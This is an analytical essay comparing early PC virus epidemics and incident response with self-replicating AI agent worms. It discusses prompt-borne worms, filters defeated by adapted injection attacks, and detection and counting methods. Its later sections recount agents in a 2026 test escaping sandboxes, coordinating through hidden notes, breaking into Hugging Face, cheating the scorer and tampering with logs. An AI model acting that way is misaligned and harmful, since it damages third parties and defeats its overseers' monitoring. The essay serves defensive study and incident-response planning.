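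Hutchins therefore recommends much the same precautions as Guan and colleagues, but they disagree about how much AI adds to an attack. Hutchins takes a 70% failure rate on an undefended network as a sign of weakness, but failed attempts do less to limit a worm that can retry on hijacked computers. Guan and colleagues' worm gained control of 70% of the network even though most of its attempts to take over a machine failed.

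They also differ over whether ordinary defences would work against software that can plan around them. Neither experiment can answer this, because both networks were undefended. A useful next test would be to run the same worm on a segmented network with a different password on each machine and automatic disconnection.

Until someone runs that test, Hutchins's argument is stronger for networks that already follow his advice. But he also says that attackers were winning before AI because many organisations don't follow it. An adaptive worm could spread among those organisations even if every measure he recommends works. His measures also do little against a prompt-borne worm, which acts through permissions the owner has already given the agent.

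### What a scanner can look for in AI agent software

The three methods from the PC years all have some use against AI agent software, but they suit different kinds of it.

| Kind | What to look for | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-borne worm | unexpected changes to instruction files, known malicious add-on packages, outgoing messages that repeat incoming ones | text in new wording |
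| Adaptive worm | new remote-access keys, one password used on many machines, regular connections on unusual ports | a version designed to hide these |
| Weight-carrying replicator | model files and a running model where nobody installed them, large transfers, heavy GPU use | copies on machines that normally run models |

Checking for changes seems the most promising method against a worm like the one in *AgentWorm* (2026), the renamed ClawWorm paper, because that worm persists in the agent's main configuration file. A program outside the agent's control could store a checksum of this file and raise an alarm when the file changes. Some agents legitimately edit their own files, which would cause false alarms, as self-modifying programs did on the PC. Owners could reduce these false alarms by keeping permanent instructions in a separate file that the agent cannot change.

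A monitor could also look for copying. An agent infected with AgentWorm adds the complete worm text to its messages in a shared channel, so the same passage appears first in its incoming messages and then in its outgoing ones. If another agent hesitates, the infected agent tries again with new arguments, and these messages will vary.

Scanning for particular wording is much weaker. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a system of three language models that writes worm text which keeps working after an agent has summarised or paraphrased it. A signature taken from one version could easily miss the next. Washburn's viruses caused a similar problem, but a worm in plain language has no encrypted body for an emulator to recover. The nearest equivalent to emulation would be to show the text to an isolated decoy agent and see whether the agent tries to pass it on. This would take several trials,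 since a worm may not work every time.

Some products, such as Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, use a trained model to judge whether a text contains hostile instructions, however they are worded. Both were available by 2025. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, including filters of this kind, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The tests covered hostile instructions in general rather than worms, but anyone releasing a worm could adapt it to a filter in the same way. Buyers should therefore ask vendors for results from outside testers who knew how the filter worked and tried to defeat it.

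A safer approach is to restrict all untrusted text instead of trying to recognise the worm. The defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* labels everything that comes from an untrusted source, keeps the label when an agent saves the text to a file, and limits what an agent can do after reading it. The paper includes a proof that under these rules an attacker's text cannot trigger a high-risk action after being saved and read back later. This is consistent with Cohen's result because the system never has to decide which texts are worms. The labelling resembles his proposal to record who had influenced each file. The guarantee holds only if the label survives every copy and paraphrase, and the restrictions may also block useful work.

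Add-on packages are easier to scan because a package stays the same as it spreads. A marketplace can compare each one with known malicious packages and test new ones on a decoy agent before publishing them.

Some scanners, including those Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, also check AI model files for hidden code that would run when someone opened the file. They would not identify a replicator, because its model can be the same legitimate file that many other people have downloaded. Air and colleagues had each copy bring its agent program and prompt as well as the model, and those small files would make better signatures. Without such signatures, a defender has to notice a model running on a machine where it doesn't belong, which requires an accurate list of authorised models.

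An adaptive worm leaves traces in network traffic. The worm that Guan and colleagues built regularly contacted other machines on unusual ports, installed its own remote-access keys and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. They warn that a criminal's version might delete logs or imitate normal traffic. Their worm could change its own code, so they did not trust its logs and also checked each machine directly. Brain, an early PC virus, had made a similar precaution necessary.

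Cleaned systems can also be reinfected. Cohen warned in 1984 that a cleaned program could catch the virus again if the system kept running, unless the cure spread faster than the virus. Hutchins describes a modern equivalent: staff reinstall one computer while the intruder, who still has working passwords, moves to another. To remove an adaptive worm or a replicator, staff would have to disconnect the affected machines first, then rebuild them and change every password the software could have read. For a prompt-borne worm, the owner would need to restore the agent's instruction files from a clean copy and check its memory, add-on packages and old messages. If the worm's text remains in any of these, the agent may read it and become infected again.

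## Counting infections and warning the public

The right size of response to a virus depends on how many machines have it, and cleaning one machine doesn't show that. If one PC in a thousand is infected, a company can send somebody to clean it, but if one in seven is infected, the company may have to stop its staff from exchanging disks. In early 1992 newspapers printed estimates near one in seven for a single virus, Michelangelo, while IBM's records showed a rate much closer to one in a thousand for all viruses together.

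### Why the early figures were poor

Many early estimates came from companies that sold antivirus software. Even an honest company would overestimate infections if it surveyed its customers, because people who suspect a virus are more likely to buy antivirus software. Other people counted how many different viruses existed. That number grew quickly and looked alarming in print, but most of those viruses existed only in researchers' collections.

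Victims who kept quiet lowered the infection figures, while exaggeration raised them. *Virus Technical Review*, an appeal for infection reports posted in February 1989, offered to keep reports confidential and use them only to show where viruses had spread. Nobody knew which effect was larger, so nobody could correct the figures.

Surveys didn't settle how common infections were. In 1991 the market research firm Dataquest surveyed North American organisations with 618,000 PCs between them and reported that 26% of the organisations had encountered a virus during 1990. In a March 1992 conference paper, *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White pointed out that this figure depends heavily on the size of the organisations. They assumed that every PC was equally likely to catch a virus from outside and worked back to a rate of 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs for the year. At that rate,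 an organisation with *n* PCs has a 1 − e^(−0.00042*n*) chance of at least one incident in the year, which is 4% for 100 PCs, 34% for 1,000 and 98.5% for 10,000.

The New York Times misreported another Dataquest figure, saying that 63% of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus, when the survey had counted organisations. Kephart and White estimated that such articles made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was. Dataquest's question was also ambiguous. It asked whether "any viruses" had turned up on PCs or disks and told respondents to record the number, so some apparently counted infected machines and disks instead of outbreaks.

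### IBM's count of incidents

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, of IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, collected reports of infections as they happened, rather than asking people to remember past ones. The reports came from a fixed population of PCs, which White and colleagues later put at several hundred thousand. The PCs were in many countries, though mostly in the United States, and belonged to organisations like those in the Fortune 500. Their users ran antivirus software and knew where to report a virus. For each incident, IBM recorded the place, the date, the virus and the number of infected PCs.

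An incident began when a virus got in from outside, and it included every machine the virus then reached. An infected disk caught before it infected a PC counted as an incident of size zero. If a virus came back because the cleanup had missed a disk, the researchers counted it as part of the original incident when they could tell that this had happened.

This definition let them learn about viruses in the outside world by studying a few organisations. The number of incidents depends mainly on how common viruses are elsewhere, while the size of each incident depends on how well the organisation responds. Most incidents were small, and those involving rare viruses seldom occurred close together, so the incidents probably did come from outside.

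In the last quarter of 1991 there was about one virus incident per 1,000 PCs. White and colleagues gave about the same rate for well-prepared organisations in 1995. At that rate, a company with 1,000 PCs would have about four incidents a year. The average incident in 1991 infected 1.6 PCs, so the company would clean six or seven machines a year.

Incidents had been larger, averaging 3.4 PCs, in the six months when these organisations were introducing their antivirus measures. Only 12% of incidents in that period involved more than five PCs, but they accounted for 59% of infected machines. By 1991 such incidents were down to 2.5% of the total and 19% of infected machines. Kephart and White credited the new measures, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group, so other changes may have helped. Their 1993 paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, suggests that infections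 stayed rare because staff who found one infected machine also checked its neighbours.

By early 1992, IBM had more than 700 viruses in its collection but had seen only 15% to 20% of them in actual incidents, most just once or twice. During 1991 it saw 83 different viruses. Stoned and Jerusalem caused 34% of incidents, and the ten most common viruses caused 69%. A company therefore needed to check only a few dozen viruses to know whether its scanner was good enough.

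The records also showed that forecasts based on a few early figures were unreliable. Certus, an antivirus company, had calculated that the virus problem was doubling every 1.8 months in the year to June 1990. IBM's data for the first three quarters of 1990 fitted a doubling time of 4.7 months, which would have meant nine times as many incidents by the end of 1991, but the actual increase was two and a half times.

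IBM's population was better protected than most, and Kephart and White warned that universities, homes and less careful businesses might have different results. But when they converted Dataquest's figure for the third quarter of 1991 the same way, they got 0.82 incidents per 1,000 PCs, close to their own 0.90. They acknowledged that the match could be a coincidence.

### The WildList

IBM's method required a large organisation with central reporting. Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher then at Symantec, tried a simpler method and asked other researchers which viruses their customers actually had. The CARO WILDList (1993) of 15 July has 104 entries and names ten researchers, most of them at antivirus companies, and a Finnish firm that represented one of them. A virus got on the list if two members of CARO, a closed circle of antivirus researchers, reported it or if one member knew of more than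 one infected site.

By February 1995 the list had 16 participants, from Argentina to Japan. According to The WildList's *PC Viruses in the Wild* (1995), participants had to have received a sample from a real incident and identified it before reporting a virus. The main part of the list named 106 viruses that at least two participants had reported. Another 91 had been reported by only one participant each and might have been regional outbreaks. Wells removed viruses that nobody had reported for over a year. He extended this limit to a year and a half in the July issue of *The WildList* (Wells, 1995).

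The WildList showed how many participants had reported each virus, but not how common the virus was, and the 1995 issues warned readers of this. Michelangelo was the only virus that all 16 participants reported in February 1995, but it was not among the ten that caused the most incidents in IBM's population over the year to June. AntiCMOS was among those ten, although only four participants had reported it.

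The list was also slow. In *What is Wild?*, written at IBM around 1997, Gordon estimated that a virus might appear on it two or three months after a user first found it. She still considered it by far the best resource of its kind.

A worse problem, which Bontchev identified in *The WildList*, a critique from about 1999, was that users reported a virus mainly when their antivirus program failed to deal with it. Alan Solomon had once tested this with Cascade, which seemed extinct because almost nobody reported it any more. He released a version of his program that could no longer remove Cascade, and many reports came in.

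Bontchev could measure the underreporting for one virus. Groov, which infected Microsoft Word documents, sent a file to his company's server each time it copied itself. From several hundred thousand of these files, he concluded that Groov had infected tens of thousands of machines, yet the company had received only two reports with samples. The WildList included Groov, but Bontchev asked how many viruses with only a few thousand infections were missing from the list.

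He wanted antivirus programs to automatically report what they found, with the user's permission and after removing any private text from the sample. Virus writers could still send false reports, and some already considered it an honour to be on the list.

### The Michelangelo forecasts

Few people knew of IBM's figures or of a list of viruses in the wild when newspapers began reporting on Michelangelo, a virus that overwrites part of a PC's hard disk if the machine starts on 6 March. In late January 1992 it emerged that the computer maker Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected PCs. Estimates of the total number of infections followed. Rosenberger (1992) recorded them day by day in *Michelangelo fiasco* as news agencies carried them, and Smith later asked in *The Little Virus That Didn't* where some of them had come from.

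| Date in 1992 | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | John McAfee, antivirus seller | 5 million infected PCs worldwide |
| 21 February | Tori Case, Central Point Software | up to 5 million, including 500,000 in the United States |
| 2 March | McAfee, on television | "over a million" infected |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein, University of Hamburg | 15% of PCs in Germany, 30% in Britain, 25% in the United States |
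| before 6 March | Charles Rutstein, National Computer Security Association | no more than 10,000 infected worldwide |
| 6 March | McAfee | at least 10,000 hit |
| after 6 March | USA Today and the Associated Press | a few thousand found |

McAfee told Smith that the five million figure came from a study in which 15% of the computers at 600 sites had the virus. He also said he had always given reporters a range, "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". In January, he had told the news agency UPI that Michelangelo accounted for 14% of infection reports. The two percentages are so close that someone may have confused a share of reports with a share of computers, but neither account proves it.

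The later figures were weak too. McAfee got his figure of 10,000 by counting calls from victims and guessing that these calls were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls. The few thousand that reporters found included 2,400 at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, but the institute said that 400 of its machines had a virus of any kind and that few of those had Michelangelo.

Not all the high estimates came from people with something to sell. Brunnstein ran a university laboratory, and his percentage for the United States would have meant more than five million infected PCs in that country alone.

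### Whether the alarm was false or worked

After 6 March passed with little damage, critics said the threat had been tiny and the alarm had sold software. McAfee said precautions had kept the damage low. John Schneidawind, a USA Today reporter, went further, saying "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the coverage.

Precautions can't explain the whole difference. AT&T had about 250,000 PCs and reported that two of them lost data. If 15% had been infected, as in McAfee's study, AT&T's staff would have had to prevent data loss on all but two of 37,500 infected machines. Symantec said that over 250,000 people had obtained its free removal program. Even if each of them had cleaned one infected PC, about 95% of the supposed five million would have remained. Other free programs were available, and one copy could clean several machines, but it is hard to believe that people cleaned enough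 PCs to account for the difference.

IBM's records are better evidence, because they began before the alarm. White and colleagues found that Michelangelo was not among the most common viruses before then. They estimated that about as many hard disks would fail on 6 March from ordinary faults as from the virus. Reports of all viruses rose sharply in the two weeks before that date, when many people were checking for them. Stoned turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo in those weeks.

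The same records show that the alarm did some good. Reports fell below their earlier level in the following months, partly because the alarm had led people to find infections sooner and partly because they had removed some that might have lasted for years. White and colleagues thought that organisations like those in their study would have found most of the infections within weeks anyway, but finding Michelangelo a few weeks later would have been too late. Some people must have kept their data because of the warning, even though the number behind it was wrong.

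The publicity also sold software, and shops ran out of antivirus programs in the week before 6 March. McAfee denied seeking the publicity and said it had cost him money, because his programs were shareware, which people could use before paying, and many callers had never paid. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant who had phoned the media about the virus, admitted that he had partly hoped for business, and he got one client.

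To tell whether the warning prevented damage or the threat was small all along, one would need to know how many PCs had Michelangelo before the publicity, how many infections people then removed, and how much damage occurred on PCs that nobody had checked. IBM had the first figure for its own population of PCs. The virus was due to strike every 6 March, so a count of damage in 1993, after less publicity, would have been a useful comparison.

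The coverage also included bad advice. Two commentators suggested leaving computers on from 5 to 7 March, which would fail if a computer lost power and restarted on the 6th. Several agencies wrongly reported that the virus spread through bulletin boards. Ross Greenberg, who wrote one of the free removal programs, thought the right advice was to make a backup and then use a DOS command that rewrites the hard disk's start-up code, but that this was too dull to print. By the morning of 7 March, the major news agencies had stopped writing about viruses.

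### Counting infected AI agents

The published figures on self-propagating AI agent software measure how often a worm works in laboratory tests, not how many agents or machines are infected. Similarly, the size of IBM's virus collection did not show how many PCs were infected. There is no known outbreak to count, but if counting starts only after one, there will be no earlier level to compare it with.

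Companies that run large models on their own servers can best measure prompt-borne worms, because every request from an agent using one of these models passes through their systems. They could search a fixed sample of agents for instructions that arrive in one message and leave in another. They would have to count infected agents rather than messages, since one agent may send the same text many times. Bontchev had to make the same correction for Groov, because each infected machine had sent his company several files.

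They can't see agents that run on open-weight models elsewhere because, as Nolan explains, no company controls where people run those models. Hosting companies could count rented machines on which a model appeared without the customer's knowledge. Network operators could look for unusual transfers, but a small model of 4.5 gigabytes is about the size of a film and would not stand out much on a home connection.

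Published misuse reports from such companies are of limited help here. Anthropic's disclosure of the espionage campaign that used its Claude Code agent, for instance, describes one case in detail, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many agents the company examined and how likely its methods were to catch a similar case.

A provider could publish a useful figure even if it found nothing. If it followed 10,000 agents for three months and saw no worm, it could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.3 incidents per 1,000 agents per quarter, provided it would have detected any incident and the incidents were independent. At the rate IBM recorded for PC viruses in late 1991, it would have expected about ten incidents. The provider could test its detection method by planting harmless self-copying messages and counting how many its staff found.

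### The "AI worms" of October 2026

Anthropic published its warning about small self-copying models on 12 October 2026. The warning was a forecast, since only a larger model had spread in the company's tests.

Most headlines the next day kept the uncertainty. The agency report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026), said that small models "may be only months away" from behaving like a worm. CBS News used similar wording in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, though its opening sentence described the worms infesting people's homes. The exception was the headline of Landymore (2026), *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, which turned a forecast about what models might become able to do into a prediction that they would do it. The article's summary was more careful.

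Objections appeared much faster than in 1992. The Washington Post questioned the Michelangelo estimates within a week, but the Associated Press did not carry conflicting opinions until 4 March, three weeks after the figure of five million first appeared. Nolan quoted a critic of Anthropic's experiment the day after it was published. Within a week, a Japanese trade column, クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026), carried the accusation of stirring up fear in its headline. At the end of the month, Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, judged the threat "less novel than it seems".

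Anthropic also gave reporters no estimate of infected machines to exaggerate, and it described its experiments, so outsiders could criticise them. It doesn't sell a cure for AI worms, but it competes with the freely downloadable models that the warning is about. That is a reason to look closely at the evidence but not to dismiss it.

If no such worm has appeared by the end of 2027, people will be able to argue about this warning as they did about the Michelangelo virus. Critics can say the danger was never real, and Anthropic can say device makers took precautions. A survey now of how many smart ovens and TV boxes accept outside connections without a login, repeated a year later, would help settle the argument. Anthropic's experiment could not provide that figure because none of its test machines required a login.

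## Coordinating an emergency

A company that found the Stoned virus could clean its PCs at its own pace, because floppy-disk viruses took months to become common. The worm that appeared on the Internet on 2 November 1988 reached about 1,000 computers in one night. The people who could stop it worked at universities and laboratories across the United States and had no agreed way to contact one another. Within five weeks the US government had an emergency team answering calls, but teams in different countries took years to learn to work together.

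### The worm of November 1988

Robert Morris, a Cornell University graduate student, wrote the worm for certain versions of Unix and was later convicted for releasing it. It could enter a computer through a debugging feature of the mail program sendmail that let a sender run code on the receiving machine, or through a programming error in fingerd, a program that provided information about a computer's users. It also guessed passwords and spread between computers that let each other's users log in without a password. Morris apparently intended a harmless experiment, but the worm left machines too busy to do their normal work.

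More than 75 researchers and administrators met on 8 November to establish what had happened. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) contain a chronology drawn from their accounts. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at Harvard, put the number of infected machines at more than 15 by 1 a.m. Eastern time on 3 November and about 1,000 by 4 a.m. If both figures are roughly right, the number doubled about every half hour until the overloaded network slowed the worm. Nobody knows the final total. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet.

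No agency directed the analysis. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed the worm on Wednesday evening, switched off the services it was using, and had posted a repair for sendmail on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, by 6 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday. The worm arrived as machine code, so they had to reconstruct a readable program from it to learn what else it could do. They had help from several Unix experts who happened to be in town for a workshop. A group at MIT independently did the same and finished at 5 a.m. on Friday, four hours before Berkeley. By that evening the worm was almost gone.

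The volunteers had to send their warnings and repairs over the network the worm was attacking. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, someone at Harvard posted a warning to a mailing list, naming the services that administrators should switch off or repair. It took 26 hours to reach MIT, because computers that should have relayed it were overloaded or disconnected. The MIT group had finished taking the worm apart about half an hour before the warning arrived.

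Disconnecting protected a site's own machines, but it also stopped the site from receiving repairs and passing on warnings. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California cut its connection at 4:48 a.m. and learned by telephone that Berkeley was working on a repair. Its staff installed the sendmail repair on one machine and reconnected it as a test, but the worm got in again, presumably through fingerd, which the repair did not cover. The Defense Communications Agency's monitoring centre had not spotted the worm, because machines often went down and the traffic looked routine. It learned of the attack from outside callers at about 5 a.m. on Thursday. The agency cut the mail links between the military and research networks late that morning and did not restore them until Friday.

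Los Alamos National Laboratory did worst. It had no Unix expert, and much of its information came through people who didn't understand it. Staff received conflicting advice about the repairs, could not tell who had written them, and did not get a copy of the first repair until Thursday evening. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes researchers elsewhere wondering whether a repair might itself be a virus, and whether the person on the telephone was really from MIT. The response still succeeded because many of the experts already knew one another.

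The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had trouble getting a sample. Late on Thursday it connected a specially protected computer to the network to catch the worm, and it waited until half past midnight on Saturday for a copy. By then other groups had been studying theirs for two days. The laboratory estimated its total effort at 500 working hours, though the worm had attacked only one or two of its machines.

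The meeting produced 11 recommendations, which the National Computer Security Center circulated on 14 November. They included a coordination centre reachable at any hour, a bank of telephone lines to broadcast repairs if the network failed, and a way to check who had written a repair. The participants also wanted legal protection for people who published repairs in good faith, and a single office to deal with the press, because nearly every site had lost time to reporters. They advised the government to stay on good terms with the "old boy network" of academic programmers, because those programmers, rather than government staff, had stopped the worm.

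### CERT and the teams that followed

The meeting had proposed a centre supported by the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST. But the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsored the Internet, acted first. It had the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), on what Slayton and Clarke call a handshake agreement. The Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December, 34 days after the worm appeared, and CERT received its first call that night.

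CERT could start so quickly because it began with very little. It had four part-time staff at the end of the first week, and some of the early staff had never worked in computer security. The staff answered the telephone and email in shifts, wrote down what people reported, and passed it to specialists who kept ordinary office hours. One of the early staff, Georgia Killcrece, had been the director's administrative assistant and later led CERT's work helping other teams get started. This service gave administrators much of what they had lacked in November, when they did not know whom to call.

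Other parts of the government soon set up their own teams. The Energy Department created CIAC, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability, at Livermore. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains that the department had more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites, enough to justify its own team. The Defense Communications Agency set up a third team at the research institute SRI International for users of the military network. The Council noted that, as of 1991, none of the three teams had faced an emergency on the scale of the 1988 worm.

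None of these teams had the job of helping ordinary PC owners. CERT served the Internet, and its charter was based on the expectation that every other network would get its own team. That plan left out viruses that spread on floppy disks, which belonged to no network. CIAC did issue advice on PC viruses, because the Energy Department's staff used PCs, and Kenneth van Wyk, who ran the VIRUS-L mailing list, joined CERT in June 1989. But small firms, like the British printing company with the nVIR virus, still depended on antivirus companies, unpaid volunteers and friends.

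Money and authority probably explain most of this difference. DARPA paid for the Internet, and a few hundred institutions used it, so one agency could decide that the network needed an emergency service and create one. Nobody was in a similar position for PCs. Viruses had been infecting them for almost seven years when CERT opened, and their owners had no comparable public service.

### The worm that looked like several

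In October 1989 a worm called WANK, for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, infected computers around the world on DECnet, a separate network that NASA and other research bodies used. Several emergency teams existed by then, and 79 people had registered for a first workshop on incident response that summer. Yet computer scientists at different sites again analysed the worm independently. According to Slayton and Clarke, each made small errors, and their descriptions differed enough to obscure that they were all studying the same worm.

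Groups working independently can catch each other's mistakes by comparing their analyses. In 1989 the groups had no trusted channel for doing so. Responders later said they could have acted faster if they had been able to share information "among trusted individuals".

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, says it was founded in 1990 because of the WANK worm. It began as the "CERT System", with CERT and ten other teams, and took its present name in 1992 because the old one suggested that everything revolved around Pittsburgh. Nine of the first 11 members were US government agencies. When NIST publicly announced FIRST in March 1993, it had 21 member teams, five from Europe and the rest from the US.

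Slayton and Clarke interviewed 15 early incident responders to find out why cooperation spread so slowly. Teams exchanged sensitive details only with people they had met, which explains much of the delay. A report of a break-in reveals the victim's weaknesses, and the person receiving it might gossip, work for a competitor or be an intruder. Van Wyk, who organised the first of the forum's small technical meetings, recalled that people talked more openly there than at the annual conference because the public could not attend. Everyone went out to a restaurant afterwards, and trust, he said, "slowly gets built up".

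This worked best for people who lived near one another. In September 1996, 42 of FIRST's 59 members were still American. Japan and Korea had national teams by 1996, but teams from the two countries joined only in 1998. FIRST held no annual conference in the eastern hemisphere until 1999, and the first African members joined in 2010.

FIRST tried to make membership depend less on friendship. A candidate needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to say whom it served, whom to contact and how it could communicate securely. But a team that knew nobody in FIRST still had to find a sponsor. Germany's academic team joined after a CERT manager who had met one of its founders at a conference vouched for it. The antivirus researchers in CARO had a similar problem with outsiders who offered samples.

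Members also worried about commercial teams, which made up 39% of the membership by 1996. A task force thought competition, or confidentiality agreements with paying customers, might keep these teams from cooperating. The worry faded, partly because many early responders moved to private companies and kept their contacts. Slayton and Clarke conclude that the system developed without a central plan, with some parts becoming global and others staying regional.

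Australian universities formed a response team only after intruders used their computers to attack American and European government sites in 1992. The universities feared losing research money, because NASA helped pay for the country's network connection. The Australian government turned down their application for funding, so the team opened with little money in March 1993, more than four years after CERT.

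### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

The most relevant test of a modern response system came from a worm that spread through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. Npm is run by a single operator, like the package marketplace through which the laboratory worm ClawWorm spread most reliably. The npm worm, however, did not need a language model to spread.

The worm ran when somebody installed an infected package. It searched the machine for passwords and access tokens and published what it found in a public repository named "Shai-Hulud". If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of other packages that the same programmer maintained, which could then infect anyone who installed them.

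Defenders detected the worm quickly. The first infected packages appeared on 14 September 2025, and GitHub, which operates npm, says it learned of the attack that day. A programmer posted a public warning on 15 September, and several security companies published analyses in the following days. GitHub removed more than 500 infected package versions and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued its alert on 23 September, after most of this work was done.

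The companies duplicated some of each other's work, and their lists of infected packages ranged from about 40 in early reports to several hundred later. A programmer who checked only an early list could have missed an infection. But unlike with most PC viruses, everyone used the same name for the worm, because its author had supplied one, and everyone knew which operator could remove the packages.

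The worm returned about ten weeks later, in late November 2025, in a version that infected nearly 800 packages and created more than 25,000 repositories of stolen data. In September, GitHub had announced stricter rules for publishing packages, but many of the older, long-lasting access tokens were due to keep working until 9 December, about two weeks after the new version was released. GitHub had removed the infected packages promptly, but changing how millions of programmers publish their work takes much longer.

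The new version also made removal risky. If it could neither steal data nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, warned that if GitHub deleted all the worm's repositories at once, or npm cancelled all the stolen tokens, thousands of infected machines might destroy their owners' data at the same time. Each step would be reasonable on its own, but the operators would need to agree on the order and warn victims to disconnect first.

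AI agents rely on the same registries. In the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan argues that nearly all of the year's AI agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the packages and services people use to build programs. Vuksan's company sells protection for that supply chain, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the case that prompted the summer's disclosures.

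### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had started each agent in its own sandbox. The agents collaborated by leaving notes for one another, but they did not copy themselves from machine to machine. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how fast a replicator would spread, but it is the best available test of who notices an attack by AI agents and who tells whom.

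Programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the early events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. The later dates in this table come from the companies' statements and an outside investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task finds that it can write files to Artifactory, the service that supplies OpenAI's agents with packages |
| mid-May | Another agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file, and others begin to read and write notes |
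| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet indirectly |
| 26 June | Agents exploit an unknown flaw in Artifactory and run commands on it |
| 4 July | The activity overloads Artifactory, and OpenAI repairs it and deletes the notes |
| 7–13 July | About 1,200 agents use an unsanctioned message board, and some attack Hugging Face |
| week before 21 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in |
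| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their report |

OpenAI had a chance to stop this on 4 July, when a breakdown in its package service led it to discover the notes that agents had been leaving for about seven weeks. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company cancelled the stolen credentials, repaired the flaw and reported it. Those are the right steps after a break-in by an outsider, but the agents were still running, and within days they were coordinating through a message board again.

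Hugging Face noticed the attack on itself. The Decoder reports that its analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, which took OpenAI at least a week from the first problematic behaviour. According to Willison, OpenAI found out after its own investigation showed that the agents had Hugging Face credentials. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

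The victim could see an attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know there was a victim. A telephone call brought the two sets of information together. No emergency team or government agency appears to have connected them, although the FBI had heard from one side. OpenAI made its announcement on Tuesday 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), and later said that the agents had also used credentials from four other platforms. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

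OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spend six days in all at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In a summary of the same work, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted the test's answers, but to Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

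Some critics object that after an incident, AI companies turn to small research groups such as METR and Redwood instead of established incident response firms. They have a point about containment, since those firms specialise in work such as tracing stolen credentials across five platforms. But an ordinary response firm might not have known how to interpret the reasoning of 1,200 agents, and understanding the agents' motive helps predict which other tests might provoke the same behaviour. A serious case therefore needs both kinds of investigator. OpenAI also decided who could investigate and for how long, and an official team with its own powers would not have to accept those limits.

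Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models had left their test environments and entered real organisations' systems in 2026. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

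### The ten practices of October 2026

In its AI plan of July 2025, the US government had assigned NIST to prepare for such incidents by adding AI to the standards and technical equipment of incident response teams. In a presentation on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of NIST were still discussing how to define an AI incident. OpenAI's agents had started leaving notes in Artifactory at about the same time.

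In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for what most people call AI.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready |
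| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit or shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Several details of the guidance read like a response to that summer's events. Under the guidance, companies should map the places where agents could leave messages or persist, especially ways of copying model weights. They should also run drills, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Johnson notes that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that month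 that leading companies relied almost entirely on such monitoring because there was too much data for people to read.

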